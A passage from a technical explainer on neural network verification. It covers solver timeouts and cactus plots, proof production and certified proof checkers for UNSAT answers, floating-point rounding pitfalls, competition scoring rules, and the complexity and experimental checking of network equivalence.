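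A timeout also depends on the solver. Of the 2,308 MNIST queries that at least one of the three GPU solvers answered, all three answered only 948. The share was 41% for both SAT and UNSAT queries, so there is no sign of an asymmetry on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, all three answered 1,048 of the SAT queries, but none of the 102 UNSAT queries was answered by all three. Trying a second solver may therefore be a better use of time than running the first one for longer.

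The time limit for a query often depends on how many queries the benchmark contains. Kaulen and colleagues describe the rule that the limits for a whole benchmark may add up to at most six hours, which allows six queries of an hour each or 100 queries of 3.6 minutes each. The 116-second limit for ACAS Xu is six hours divided by its 186 queries.

Timeouts can be numerous enough to change a study's conclusion. Before selecting queries for Challenging Certified Training, its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a 1,000-second limit per image. The solver timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, or 5%. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that α,β-CROWN proved robust. If no timeout fell on a misclassified image, the true share of images that are both correctly classified and robust could be as high as the certified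 accuracy plus the share that timed out.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
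| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The standard network in the first row has a certified accuracy almost six percentage points higher than the wide network in the second, but this difference may reflect how hard the networks are to verify rather than how robust they are. The wide network has more than twice as many timeouts, and if most of the properties that timed out hold, it is the more robust of the two.

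The benchmark contains ten queries per network: two that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that took it 10 to 100 seconds, three that took longer and three that timed out. Timeouts therefore make up 30% of the benchmark, compared with 5% of the original queries. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the 60 queries and refuted 11, while SuperSimple proved none and refuted 11. For 21 queries, no solver found an answer.

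Vibecheck refuted one query in 4.2 seconds that no other solver could answer. If the queries appear in order of their original difficulty, as the running times suggest, this was one of the 18 that had timed out at 1,000 seconds. Two more of the 18 turned out to be SAT, and SuperSimple found both counterexamples within about half a minute. A query that times out during a long attempt at a proof can therefore still have a counterexample that a better or luckier attack finds in seconds.

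### How to read a cactus plot

Papers usually compare solvers with a cactus plot, which sorts each solver's answered queries from fastest to slowest and plots time against the number answered so far. A curve that extends further to the right means the solver answered more queries, and a steep end means that extra time brings few new answers. Timeouts do not appear, so each curve ends at the last query the solver answered.

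Ten queries from Challenging Certified Training, all on the same network, show how much the time limit matters. α,β-CROWN answered seven of them, in 6.67, 15.2, 20.0, 28.3, 181, 298 and 481 seconds. These are the seven points on its curve. Counting the answers at different limits gives:

| Time limit | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 s | 4 | 2 | 2 |
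| 100 s | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 600 s | 7 | 5 | 4 |

The leader changes three times as the time limit varies, so choosing a single limit at which to report the number of answers in effect chooses the winner. The competition has awarded no bonus for speed since 2025, so only the number of answers within its time limit counts.

A cactus plot sorts each solver's queries separately, so two solvers can have identical curves without answering any of the same queries. The plot also mixes SAT and UNSAT answers. On a benchmark with many easy violations, the flat start of the curve may consist mostly of counterexamples and the steep end mostly of proofs. Separate curves for SAT and UNSAT answers would show this.

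### Stopping hopeless runs early

The 2,994 timeouts in the certified-training study took about 35 days of computing time and produced no answers. If those runs had been identified and stopped after 100 seconds, it could have saved 31 of those days.

Kaulen, König and Hoos take up this idea in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-Based Neural Network Verification* (2025), which presents a method for deciding during a run whether to stop it. Stopping early can't produce a false UNSAT, because the solver reports "unknown", as it would after a timeout.

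Stopping runs early risks losing answers the solver would have found. In the example with ten queries, a fixed cut-off at 100 seconds would save time on the three hopeless runs but would also discard three of α,β-CROWN's seven answers, all of them proofs. The only SAT query among the ten took 20 seconds, so its answer would be kept. A useful rule therefore has to distinguish a slow proof from a hopeless one, for instance by checking whether the bounds of the open subproblems are still improving. If the rule often stops slow proofs, the results will contain fewer UNSAT answers, and the network will look less robust than it is.

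## How can an UNSAT answer be checked?

Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network once on the counterexample. An UNSAT answer usually comes with no evidence, so the user has to trust the solver. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) describes this as a problem because verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code and researchers have repeatedly reported false UNSAT answers.

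The solver can write out a proof of each UNSAT answer, which a separate, much simpler program called a proof checker then checks. Only the checker has to be correct, because if a bug leads the solver to a false UNSAT, its proof fails the check. Another remedy would be to prove the solver itself correct, but Cordeiro and colleagues regard this as infeasible for most solvers, which are complex and heavily optimised for speed.

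### A certificate for each leaf

The proof for the small network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.2) needs one split, on the first ReLU, and so has two leaves. By Farkas' lemma, each leaf has a certificate, which is a list of weights that turns the leaf's constraints into a contradiction. On the active leaf, every weight is 1:

| Constraint | Source | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| x − a₁ = 0 | the split (first ReLU active) | 1 |
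| a₂ − x + 0.2 ≥ 0 | a ReLU's output is never below its input | 1 |
| a₁ − a₂ − 0.3 ≥ 0 | negated property | 1 |
| −0.1 ≥ 0 | weighted sum | |

All the variables cancel, which leaves the false statement 0 ≥ 0.1. On the inactive leaf, the constraints a₁ = 0, a₂ ≥ 0 and a₁ − a₂ ≥ 0.3 combine in the same way to give 0 ≥ 0.3.

To check a leaf, a program multiplies each constraint by its weight, adds the results and checks that the sum is a contradiction. It also checks that no inequality has a negative weight, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. Equations can have weights of either sign. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the weights.

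In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended Marabou, a solver that uses the simplex method, to produce such proofs. As far as they knew, it was the first solver to do so. Their certificates contain one weight per equation. The checker uses these weights to combine the equations, then inserts the variables' bounds into the combined equation.

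Their example has two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs in a row. On the leaf where both ReLUs are active, three equations matter:

x₁ − x₂ − z₁ = 0, −2a₁ − z₂ = 0, z₁ − a₁ = 0.

With the weights −2, 1 and −2, they add up to

−2x₁ + 2x₂ − z₂ = 0.

The left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, because x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≤ 1 and z₂ ≥ 0. It therefore cannot equal 0, so the leaf is UNSAT.

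The solver gets these weights with almost no extra computation. Simplex adds multiples of equations to one another, so the solver only has to record which multiples went into each new equation. When a new equation leads to a contradiction, its record is the certificate.

### The proof tree

A complete proof is a tree that mirrors the solver's search. The root is the query, each inner node is a split and each leaf holds a certificate. The checker works through the tree as follows:

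1. Confirm that the root contains the query the user asked about.
2. At each split, confirm that the two branches are the active and inactive sides of a ReLU in the network.
3. Add the constraints from each split to the branch below it.
4. At each leaf, compute the weighted sum and confirm the contradiction.

Step 2 is essential. With c = 0.4 instead of 0.2, the small network's query is SAT, but the certificate for the inactive leaf is still valid. A faulty solver could output a tree with only that leaf, and every certificate in it would pass. The checker rejects this tree in step 2 because the active branch is missing.

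A tree with L leaves has L − 1 splits, so the proof grows with the number of splits. Its size also depends on which ReLUs the solver splits first. Some queries may have no short proof in any format (see the section on complexity).

### Bounds derived during the search

Solvers tighten the bounds on neurons as they run, and later steps rely on the new bounds. A single run can include many thousands of these updates, and most may not contribute to the final contradiction, so storing a separate proof for each would waste a lot of memory.

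Isac and colleagues instead keep two lists of weights per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. The weights are used to combine equations so that each bound follows directly from the query and the splits. In their example, the solver first finds z₁ ≥ 1 from z₁ = x₁ − x₂, then a₁ ≥ 1 from a₁ = z₁. Using the weights for a₁'s lower bound, the two equations combine into a₁ = x₁ − x₂, which gives a₁ ≥ 1 directly. The lists take up space proportional to the number of variables times the number of equations, however many bounds the solver derives.

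Some bounds don't follow from any weighted sum because they depend on the shape of the ReLU. If the solver splits the small network on the second ReLU first, the inactive branch has x ≤ 0.2, so z₁ ≤ 0.2 follows from the linear constraints. The next bound, a₁ ≤ 0.2, holds only because a ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

The proof stores such a step as a lemma containing the weights used to derive z₁ ≤ 0.2 and the name of the rule that the solver applied. The checker accepts only rules on a fixed list. Here the lemma closes the inactive branch and a similar one closes the active branch, so the proof still has only two leaves, but it also contains two lemmas.

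*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that solvers record many lemmas as they go, which makes proofs extremely large and slows down the checker. It presents algorithms that shrink finished proofs. The best one reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%.

### Proofs for ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues tested their version of Marabou on 180 queries, four properties for each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of them. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves altogether, or about 12,900 per proof. An ACAS Xu network has 305 hidden and output neurons, each with its own equation, so if every leaf stored a weight for each equation, an average proof would contain about four million numbers.

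The checker rejected only 77 leaves, about one in 19,000. But one rejected leaf creates a gap in the whole proof, and the 77 were spread over 16 queries, so 97 of the 113 proofs (86%) passed completely.

Isac and colleagues gave each rejected leaf to cvc5, a general-purpose SMT solver, which confirmed all 77 as UNSAT in under 20 seconds each. Marabou's answers were right and only the certificates were wrong, probably because of rounding errors. General-purpose SMT solvers are far too slow for entire networks, but a leaf is a much simpler problem. They suggest combining solvers this way in general, with a fast solver doing most of the search and a more precise one handling the few leaves that fail the check.

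Producing the proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average. Isac and colleagues describe checking as shorter than solving "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which probably means it took about a third as long.

The 5.7% does not include any slowdown from switching off parts of Marabou. For the experiments, the researchers disabled several components for tightening bounds that could not yet produce proofs, and Elboher and colleagues point out that losing such optimisations slows a solver down. The proofs also did not cover Marabou's simplification of each query, which happened before it began recording. If that step had introduced an error, the checker could have accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement.

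### Proving the checker correct

A checker can also make mistakes, especially if it rounds. Suppose the constants in a weighted sum are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. They add up to exactly 0, so there is no contradiction. But in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 is about −0.00000000000000003. A checker that looks only for a negative number would accept this as proof that the leaf is UNSAT.

Marabou's own checker is part of the solver, so researchers wrote a separate one to make the checks independent and more precise. They wrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker uses exact numbers of unlimited length, so it doesn't round, and Imandra can verify its code.

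Exact arithmetic and verified code make the checker slower, so *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) offers several modes. The user can choose between verified data structures and faster ones, and can also let the checker accept some parts of a proof unchecked. Skipping those checks saves time but gives up part of the guarantee.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) report in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* a full proof that the checker is correct, meaning that if it accepts a certificate, the query is UNSAT. They expect this to let interactive theorem provers, which mathematicians and engineers use to build large formal proofs, call neural network solvers the way many already call SMT solvers. A proof about an aircraft's control system could then use a verified fact about the system's neural network as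 one step.

### Proofs for other solvers

Marabou's format is designed for solvers based on simplex. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* defines the activation pattern tree proof, a format that does not depend on the solver, and proves that its checking algorithm is correct. Different solvers can use the format because any solver that splits on ReLUs can describe its search as a tree of active and inactive choices, regardless of how it computes bounds.

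A solver that lists only the branches in its proof has little extra to record, but the checker has to find the contradiction in each leaf itself. If the solver also supplies the weights, the checker only has to add up constraints, but the proof file is larger and fewer solvers can produce it.

Elboher and colleagues want to make proofs smaller by proving the property for a smaller network. Their method removes neurons with similar bounds and replaces their contribution to the next layer with an interval. For example, suppose one neuron's output lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and another's between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer multiplies them by 1 and −2. Together they contribute between −0.8 and −0.3. The abstract network drops both neurons and allows any value in that interval, so it can produce every output the original can, and possibly others.

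The proof then has two parts. The first shows that the abstract network covers the original, and the second shows that the property holds for the abstract network. Together they imply that the property holds for the original.

If the abstraction is too coarse, the solver finds a violation that the original network doesn't have. In the small network, replacing the second ReLU with the interval from 0 to 0.8 would let y reach 1, far above the limit of 0.3. The method then makes the abstract network larger and more precise, and tries again. It produces proofs only after a solver returns UNSAT, so it doesn't spend time on proofs for abstractions that fail. Elboher and colleagues expect much smaller proofs, but they describe the work as preliminary and leave the measurements for later.

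### Rounding in the deployed network

Even a correct proof may not apply to the program that a company deploys, because that program rounds after each operation. Suppose someone adds the following term to the output of the small network:

x − ((10¹⁷ + x) − 10¹⁷).

In exact arithmetic, this term is always 0, so the property still holds and a checker would rightly accept a proof of it. But around 10¹⁷, neighbouring numbers in the 64-bit format are 16 apart, so for any x between −1 and 1, 10¹⁷ + x rounds to 10¹⁷ and the term equals x instead of 0. At x = 1, the deployed network outputs 1.2, four times the limit.

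Attackers can exploit rounding. Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 how to build a network with numbers of very different sizes, so that rounding makes a complete solver miss behaviour that the network really has. In the same year, Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that ordinary image classifiers are vulnerable too. They found misclassified images within the range that a solver had declared safe.

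Proof checking helps with only part of this problem. An exact checker will reject the proof if rounding inside the solver caused a false UNSAT. But if the difference arises because the deployed network rounds, the proof is valid and the checker will accept it.

A solver can protect against the second kind of error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the range also covers what the deployed network computes. In a description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness on ordinary processors but make no such claim for graphics cards, which PyRAT uses for larger networks.

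ACT includes a simpler safeguard. It runs the network on sample inputs and compares the neurons' values with the bounds it has computed. A value outside its bounds reveals a bug. This test is fast but, like an attack, it can expose errors but not rule them out.

### How the competition checks answers

Rounding also affects SAT answers, because two programs can run the same network on the same input and get slightly different outputs. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that missed a constraint by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance can turn a query that is UNSAT as written into a SAT one.

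In the small network with c = 0.2, the output y never exceeds 0.2, so the query y ≥ 0.20005 is UNSAT. But at x = 1, y is only 0.00005 too low. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, this input would count as a counterexample, so one solver could answer SAT and another UNSAT, and both would be right.

A tolerance on the inputs can cause larger errors. The narrow-spike network from the first section has a slope of about 1,000 on the sides of the spike, so moving an input by 10⁻⁴ can change the output by 0.1.

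The 2026 competition no longer allows any tolerance on inputs. The organisers ignore the outputs that a solver reports and recompute them with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. They then apply these rules:

| Input | Recomputed output | Points for the SAT answer | Effect on solvers that answered UNSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| allowed | violates the property | 10 | lose 150 points |
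| allowed | misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴ | 10 | no penalty |
| allowed | misses by more than 10⁻⁴ | −150 | no penalty |
| not allowed | any | −150 | no penalty |

In the example with y ≥ 0.20005, both solvers would still get 10 points even though they contradict each other. The organisers call the rule a compromise. It makes the results reproducible, but a counterexample very close to the limit could be classified differently on another system.

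The competition recorded 1,135 answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample:

| Solver | Answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The table's error totals for Agate and NeuralSAT include the rejected counterexamples described in the previous section, which are not false UNSAT answers. The table also omits any false UNSAT answer that no other solver refuted, so the five solvers without a recorded error, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, may have given some too.

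Proofs would close this gap, and Ladner and colleagues list requiring them for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal. Marabou produces proofs that the Imandra checker can verify, but it did not enter in 2026. The most successful entrants rely on bound propagation, which in principle also yields certificates, because each bound is a weighted sum of constraints. But the lines that replace a ReLU depend on that neuron's own bounds, so the proof would also have to justify those bounds for every unstable neuron.

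The size of the proof is another obstacle. The quadrotor proof described earlier took 1.1 billion subproblems, roughly half of which would be leaves. Even at 100 bytes per leaf, the proof would take about 55 gigabytes.

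## How is the equivalence of two networks put to a general-purpose solver?

To check whether two networks are equivalent, a user puts both into one query, gives them the same input and asks the solver for an input on which they disagree. SAT means the solver found one. UNSAT means none exists, so the networks are equivalent.

Equivalence matters when someone replaces a network with another that should do the same job. Pruning sets unimportant weights to zero, quantisation stores weights with fewer digits, and distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. Developers also retrain networks, for example to make them resist attacks. They usually check the new network's accuracy on test data, which doesn't rule out disagreements on other inputs. Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz (2020), in *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions*, also suggest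 that someone with many properties to verify on a large network could compress it, prove the small network equivalent and verify the properties on that instead.

### What "equivalent" can mean

Let f and g be two networks with the same inputs and outputs, and let X be the set of allowed inputs. Eleftheriadis and colleagues define three main criteria:

- **Strict equivalence:** f(x) = g(x) for every x in X.
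- **ε-equivalence:** ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in X. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the difference. The L₁ norm adds up the differences over all outputs, and the L∞ norm takes the largest one.
- **Argmax equivalence:** for every x in X, the highest output of f belongs to the same class as the highest output of g.

Some papers call the second criterion approximate conformance, as Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2025) note.

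A relation is transitive if "f matches g" and "g matches h" together imply "f matches h". Strict and argmax equivalence are transitive, but ε-equivalence is not. For example, if three networks always output 0, 0.08 and 0.16 and ε = 0.1, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third are 0.16 apart. If a company checks each update only against the previous version, the network could be almost 10ε away from the original after ten updates.

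Neither ε-equivalence nor argmax equivalence implies the other. The scores (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) differ by only 0.02 per class but give different classes. Doubling all of a network's scores never changes the class, but it can change the scores by more than ε.

Kleine Büning and colleagues also define a looser criterion for classifiers, top-k equivalence, which requires f's first choice to be among g's k highest classes. For k above 1, it is neither transitive nor symmetric. As an example of the asymmetry, suppose f ranks an image as cat, lorry, dog, and g ranks it as dog, cat, lorry. With k = 2, the criterion holds for this image because f's first choice, cat, is g's second. If f and g are swapped, it fails because g's first choice, dog, is f's third.

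### The joint query

The small network from the earlier sections, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.2), has a mirror image that computes the same function with different ReLUs:

y′ = 0.2 − ReLU(0.2 − x) + ReLU(−x).

The query for strict equivalence is:

| Part of the query | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Shared input | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
| First network | z₁ = x; z₂ = x − 0.2; a₁ = ReLU(z₁); a₂ = ReLU(z₂); y = a₁ − a₂ |
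| Second network | z₃ = 0.2 − x; z₄ = −x; a₃ = ReLU(z₃); a₄ = ReLU(z₄); y′ = 0.2 − a₃ + a₄ |
| Negated equivalence | y ≠ y′ |

For ε-equivalence, the last row becomes |y − y′| ≥ ε. If the networks have several outputs, the negation of strict equivalence is an "or" that requires at least one output to differ between the networks.

Proving equivalence requires tighter bounds than proving the property y < 0.3 did. The triangle relaxation of all four ReLUs allows y − y′ to be anywhere between −0.9 and 0.9, although the true difference is always 0. The solver therefore splits on the first ReLU. If that ReLU is inactive, x is at most 0, all four ReLUs are stable and the difference is exactly 0. If it is active, the relaxation still allows differences between −0.16 and 0.16. These bounds prove ε-equivalence for ε = 0.2, but strict equivalence requires another split because the relaxation must rule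 out every nonzero difference.

The joint query also has more activation patterns. A network with 20 ReLUs has about a million, and two such networks together have about a trillion. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) warns that adding copies of a network to a query can increase solving time exponentially.

The first version of VNN-LIB, the common query language, supported only one network per query, so users had to merge the two models into one file. Roy and colleagues object that merging keeps solvers from sharing bounds between copies of the same network, and that nobody deploys the merged file. Version 2.0 lets users include several networks in one query and declare that one is equal or isomorphic to another.

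For argmax equivalence with two classes, let f's scores be y₁ and y₂ and g's scores be y₁′ and y₂′. The networks disagree if

(y₁ ≥ y₂ and y₂′ > y₁′) or (y₂ > y₁ and y₁′ ≥ y₂′).

The mix of ≥ and > means class 1 wins a tie. If all four comparisons were ≥, a network could fail to match itself, because an input with tied scores would count as class 1 in one copy and class 2 in the other. With ten classes, the "or" has 90 cases, one for each ordered pair of different classes.

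### Why equivalence is coNP-complete

Checking strict equivalence is coNP-complete, as is verifying a property of one network. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, shows that a "no" answer has a short certificate. As with one network, the certificate includes an activation pattern, but here the pattern covers both networks and comes with the index of an output on which they differ. A linear program then finds the largest difference in that output, in either direction. If it isn't zero, the networks are not equivalent.

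The other half of the proof only needs to compare a network with the zero network, which outputs 0 for every input. The earlier translation of 3-SAT formulas into networks excluded fractional inputs with a condition on a second output. An equivalence query has no such condition, because the two networks must agree on the whole input box, including at fractional inputs. The formula's network must therefore itself output 0 at every fractional input when the formula is unsatisfiable.

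Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a network that does this. For each variable x, it computes one value for the literal "x" and one for "not x":

p = 2·ReLU(x − ½) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), q = 2·ReLU(½ − x) − 2·ReLU(−x).

As x goes from 0 to 1, q falls from 1 to 0 over the first half and p rises from 0 to 1 over the second half. Both are 0 at x = ½, so setting every variable to ½ no longer makes every clause look true. The network adds the three values in each clause, caps each sum at 1, and adds the capped sums to get M(x).

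If every input is 0 or 1, M(x) is the number of true clauses. A fractional input never scores higher than the input it rounds to (with ½ rounded down), because a literal has a positive value only if rounding makes it true. For example, the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" scores 0.5 at (0.75, 0.75, 0.25) and 1 at (1, 1, 0). For a formula with m clauses, M therefore reaches m if the formula is satisfiable and never exceeds m − 1 otherwise. One more ReLU completes the construction:

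N(x) = ReLU(M(x) − (m − 1)).

N is 0 on the entire box if the formula is unsatisfiable, and reaches 1 somewhere if it is satisfiable. N is therefore strictly equivalent to the zero network exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so deciding strict equivalence is coNP-hard.

Because of the gap between 0 and 1, the same proof covers ε-equivalence for any ε up to 1. It also covers argmax equivalence if one network outputs ½ and N(x) and the other outputs ½ and 0. The other network always chooses the first class, so the two disagree only where N(x) exceeds ½. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a separate hardness proof for ε-equivalence that works for every p-norm.

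As with ordinary verification, having few inputs doesn't make equivalence easy to check if the networks can be deep. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), deciding whether a network's output stays within ⅛ of zero for all inputs from 0 to 1 is coNP-complete, even if the network has only one input and at most four neurons per layer.

Checking robustness amounts to checking equivalence with a network that always outputs zero. Wurm adds up ReLU(score of class i − score of class j) over all classes i. The sum is zero on all allowed inputs exactly when no class scores higher than class j on any of them. In the worst case, then, equivalence belongs to the same complexity class as ordinary verification. Deciding whether any smaller network computes the same function is probably harder, because it adds a search over networks to the equivalence check. Wurm places this problem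 one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with NP and coNP.

### Identical copies

Eleftheriadis and colleagues tested their encoding with Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, on a four-core laptop with 12 GB of memory. They presented the study at the FORMATS conference in Warsaw in September 2022, and the times below come from their preprint of March 2022. They used three tasks:

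- BitVec: decide whether a string of ten bits contains at least three 1s in a row.
- MNIST: recognise handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels.
- Lane keeping: compute a steering angle from six measurements, imitating an existing controller.

They first gave Z3 two identical copies of each BitVec and MNIST network. The right answer is UNSAT, and Z3 gave it every time.

| Network (hidden layers × neurons) | Weights and constants | Strict equivalence | Argmax equivalence | Strict time per 1,000 weights |
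|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitVec, 1 × 300 | 3,902 | 1.23 s | 1.25 s | 0.32 s |
| MNIST, 1 × 10 | 7,960 | 2.5 s | 2.67 s | 0.31 s |
| MNIST, 1 × 200 | 159,010 | 48.4 s | 48.2 s | 0.30 s |
| MNIST, 1 × 2,000 | 1,590,010 | 467 s | 508 s | 0.29 s |
| MNIST, 2 × 2,000 | 5,592,010 | 1,435 s | 1,581 s | 0.26 s |

The largest query has 8,000 hidden neurons across the two copies, and Z3 answered it in about 25 minutes. No solver could search through every combination of active and inactive ReLUs in a network pair that large, so Z3 must have avoided that search.

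A likely explanation is that Z3 simplifies matching terms. Both copies have the same inputs, so the sum in each first-layer neuron is the same expression in both, and the solver can replace one with the other. The ReLU outputs then match too, as do the next layer's sums and the final outputs. The condition y ≠ y′ becomes y ≠ y, which is false, so the solver never has to split.

The measurements fit this explanation. Simplification takes time roughly proportional to the length of the formula, which matches the last column of the table. It would also take about equally long for every criterion, because once the outputs are the same expression, any claim that they differ is a contradiction. The time taken by a search should depend much more on the criterion. But Eleftheriadis and colleagues don't report what Z3 did internally, and they didn't run it with simplification switched off.

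A rescaled copy would test the explanation more directly. Doubling a hidden neuron's incoming weights and constant and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). The expressions no longer match, though, so Z3 should need much longer if the explanation is right. The study proves strict equivalence only for exact copies, so we can't tell from it how long Z3 would take to prove two differently weighted networks strictly equivalent.

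### Different networks

Eleftheriadis and colleagues then compared networks with one hidden layer to networks with two, limiting each query to ten minutes. The table shows the results for BitVec.

| Hidden neurons in the two networks | Strict | L₁, ε = 5 | L∞, ε = 10 | Argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | SAT, 0.04 s | UNSAT, 35 s | UNSAT, 48 s | SAT, 0.23 s |
| 20 and 20 | SAT, 0.08 s | SAT, 0.20 s | UNSAT, 157 s | SAT, 0.4 s |
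| 35 and 30 | SAT, 0.12 s | UNSAT, 385 s | UNSAT, 531 s | UNSAT, 182 s |
| 50 and 40 | SAT, 0.19 s | SAT, 245 s | timeout | SAT, 86 s |
| 100 and 60 | SAT, 0.35 s | timeout | out of memory | SAT, 240 s |
| 150 and 80 | SAT, 0.5 s | timeout | out of memory | SAT, 450 s |
| 200 and 100 | SAT, 0.75 s | timeout | out of memory | timeout |
| 300 and 120 | SAT, 1.13 s | timeout | timeout | timeout |

Z3 refuted strict equivalence almost at once because two separately trained networks give slightly different numbers on practically every input. Running both networks once on a random input would have refuted it too. The times in the "strict" column are also close to those for identical copies of similar size. The largest pair took 1.13 seconds, and two copies of its larger network took 1.23 seconds. Z3 probably spent most of that time in both cases reading and simplifying the formula.

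Strict equivalence is therefore mainly useful for checking changes that should preserve the function exactly, such as removing neurons that are always inactive. For retrained or distilled networks, the solver will almost certainly return SAT.

Eleftheriadis and colleagues conclude that Z3 needs much less time for SAT than for UNSAT. They attribute this partly to SAT requiring only one counterexample, while UNSAT requires ruling out every input. But the results aren't a controlled comparison, because the SAT and UNSAT times come from different pairs, criteria and thresholds. The fastest SAT answers are mostly for strict equivalence, where any input serves as a counterexample. In the argmax column, Z3's only proof took 182 seconds, while two of its counterexamples took 240 and 450 seconds, although those were for larger networks. The L₁ column is better evidence that UNSAT takes longer, because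 the pair of networks with 20 neurons each took 0.2 seconds for SAT, while the smaller pair with 10 each took 35 seconds for UNSAT.

Two of the L∞ proofs were unnecessary. The L₁ difference is never smaller than the L∞ difference, so a proof that the L₁ difference is below 5 also proves that the L∞ difference is below 10. Z3 proved the L₁ bound for the first and third pairs, but it solved their L∞ queries from scratch. The L∞ proofs took 48 and 531 seconds, compared with 35 and 385 for L₁, even though the L∞ property is weaker.

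Eleftheriadis and colleagues chose large values of ε because their classifiers' raw scores have no fixed scale. Equivalence within such a large tolerance is weak evidence that two networks choose the same class. The first pair is equivalent under both norms, but its networks choose different classes on at least one input.

The study compared five pairs of MNIST networks with up to 200 neurons per layer. Z3 refuted strict equivalence in 2.1 to 45 seconds. It also refuted the other three criteria for every pair, in 16 to 120 seconds, except for one argmax query that ran out of memory. The study therefore has no UNSAT answer for two MNIST networks of different design.

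The lane-keeping experiment compared three versions of one network, taken after 30, 35 and 40 rounds of training. Z3 disproved strict equivalence in about two seconds, but all three ε-equivalence queries timed out. The tolerance was 0.5, or about 29 degrees of steering, so Z3 could not determine whether the versions ever disagree by even that much.

### One or two changed weights

To get more UNSAT answers, Eleftheriadis and colleagues copied their smallest MNIST network, which has ten hidden neurons, and changed a few of the copy's 7,960 weights and constants at random. They then compared the copy with the original.

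| Weights changed | L₁, ε = 5 | L∞, ε = 10 | Argmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | UNSAT, 2.5 s | UNSAT, 2.6 s | UNSAT, 2.7 s |
| 1 | UNSAT, 30 s | UNSAT, 30 s | timeout |
| 2 | timeout | timeout | timeout |

This also fits the explanation that Z3 simplifies matching terms. Changing one weight in the first layer affects one hidden neuron, which feeds into all ten outputs. None of the output expressions match any more, so Z3 has to search.

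Yet the two norm queries are easy to prove by hand if the changes were as small as they seem to be. The study gives a value range of 0.000001 to 0.1, presumably the size of the change. Of the 7,960 numbers, 7,840 are weights that connect a pixel to a hidden neuron. A pixel's value is at most 1, so changing one of these weights by 0.1 changes the neuron's sum by at most 0.1, and the ReLU doesn't enlarge the change. Each output then changes by at most 0.1 times the weight that connects it to that neuron. That weight would have to be at least 100 to change an output by 10, which is implausible for an ordinary trained network.

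With two changed weights, the same argument gives at most twice the change, but Z3 found no proof in ten minutes. So the difficulty comes from posing the problem as two complete networks whose outputs the solver compares at the end. Differential verification, explained in the next section, instead tracks the difference between the networks layer by layer.

The argmax query with one changed weight probably has a counterexample. Two classes almost certainly tie for first place on some possible images, and a small change to a weight switches the top class on some of the images close to a tie. These images occupy a very small part of the input space, so the solver could easily miss them. The timeout therefore isn't evidence that the networks always choose the same class.

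Eleftheriadis and colleagues suggest giving the joint query to dedicated neural network verifiers or encoding it as a mixed-integer program.

### Mixed-integer programs on restricted inputs

Kleine Büning and colleagues had already used a mixed-integer encoding in 2020. They encoded the ReLUs of both networks with the switches described earlier, but asked the solver for the largest violation instead of any violation. For ε-equivalence, the solver maximises ‖f(x) − g(x)‖, and the networks are equivalent if the maximum is at most ε. The user therefore learns how far apart the networks' outputs can get, whereas a plain SAT answer may come with a difference that barely exceeds ε.

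For classifiers, let j be f's first choice. The solver maximises

(k-th highest score of g) − (score of g for class j).

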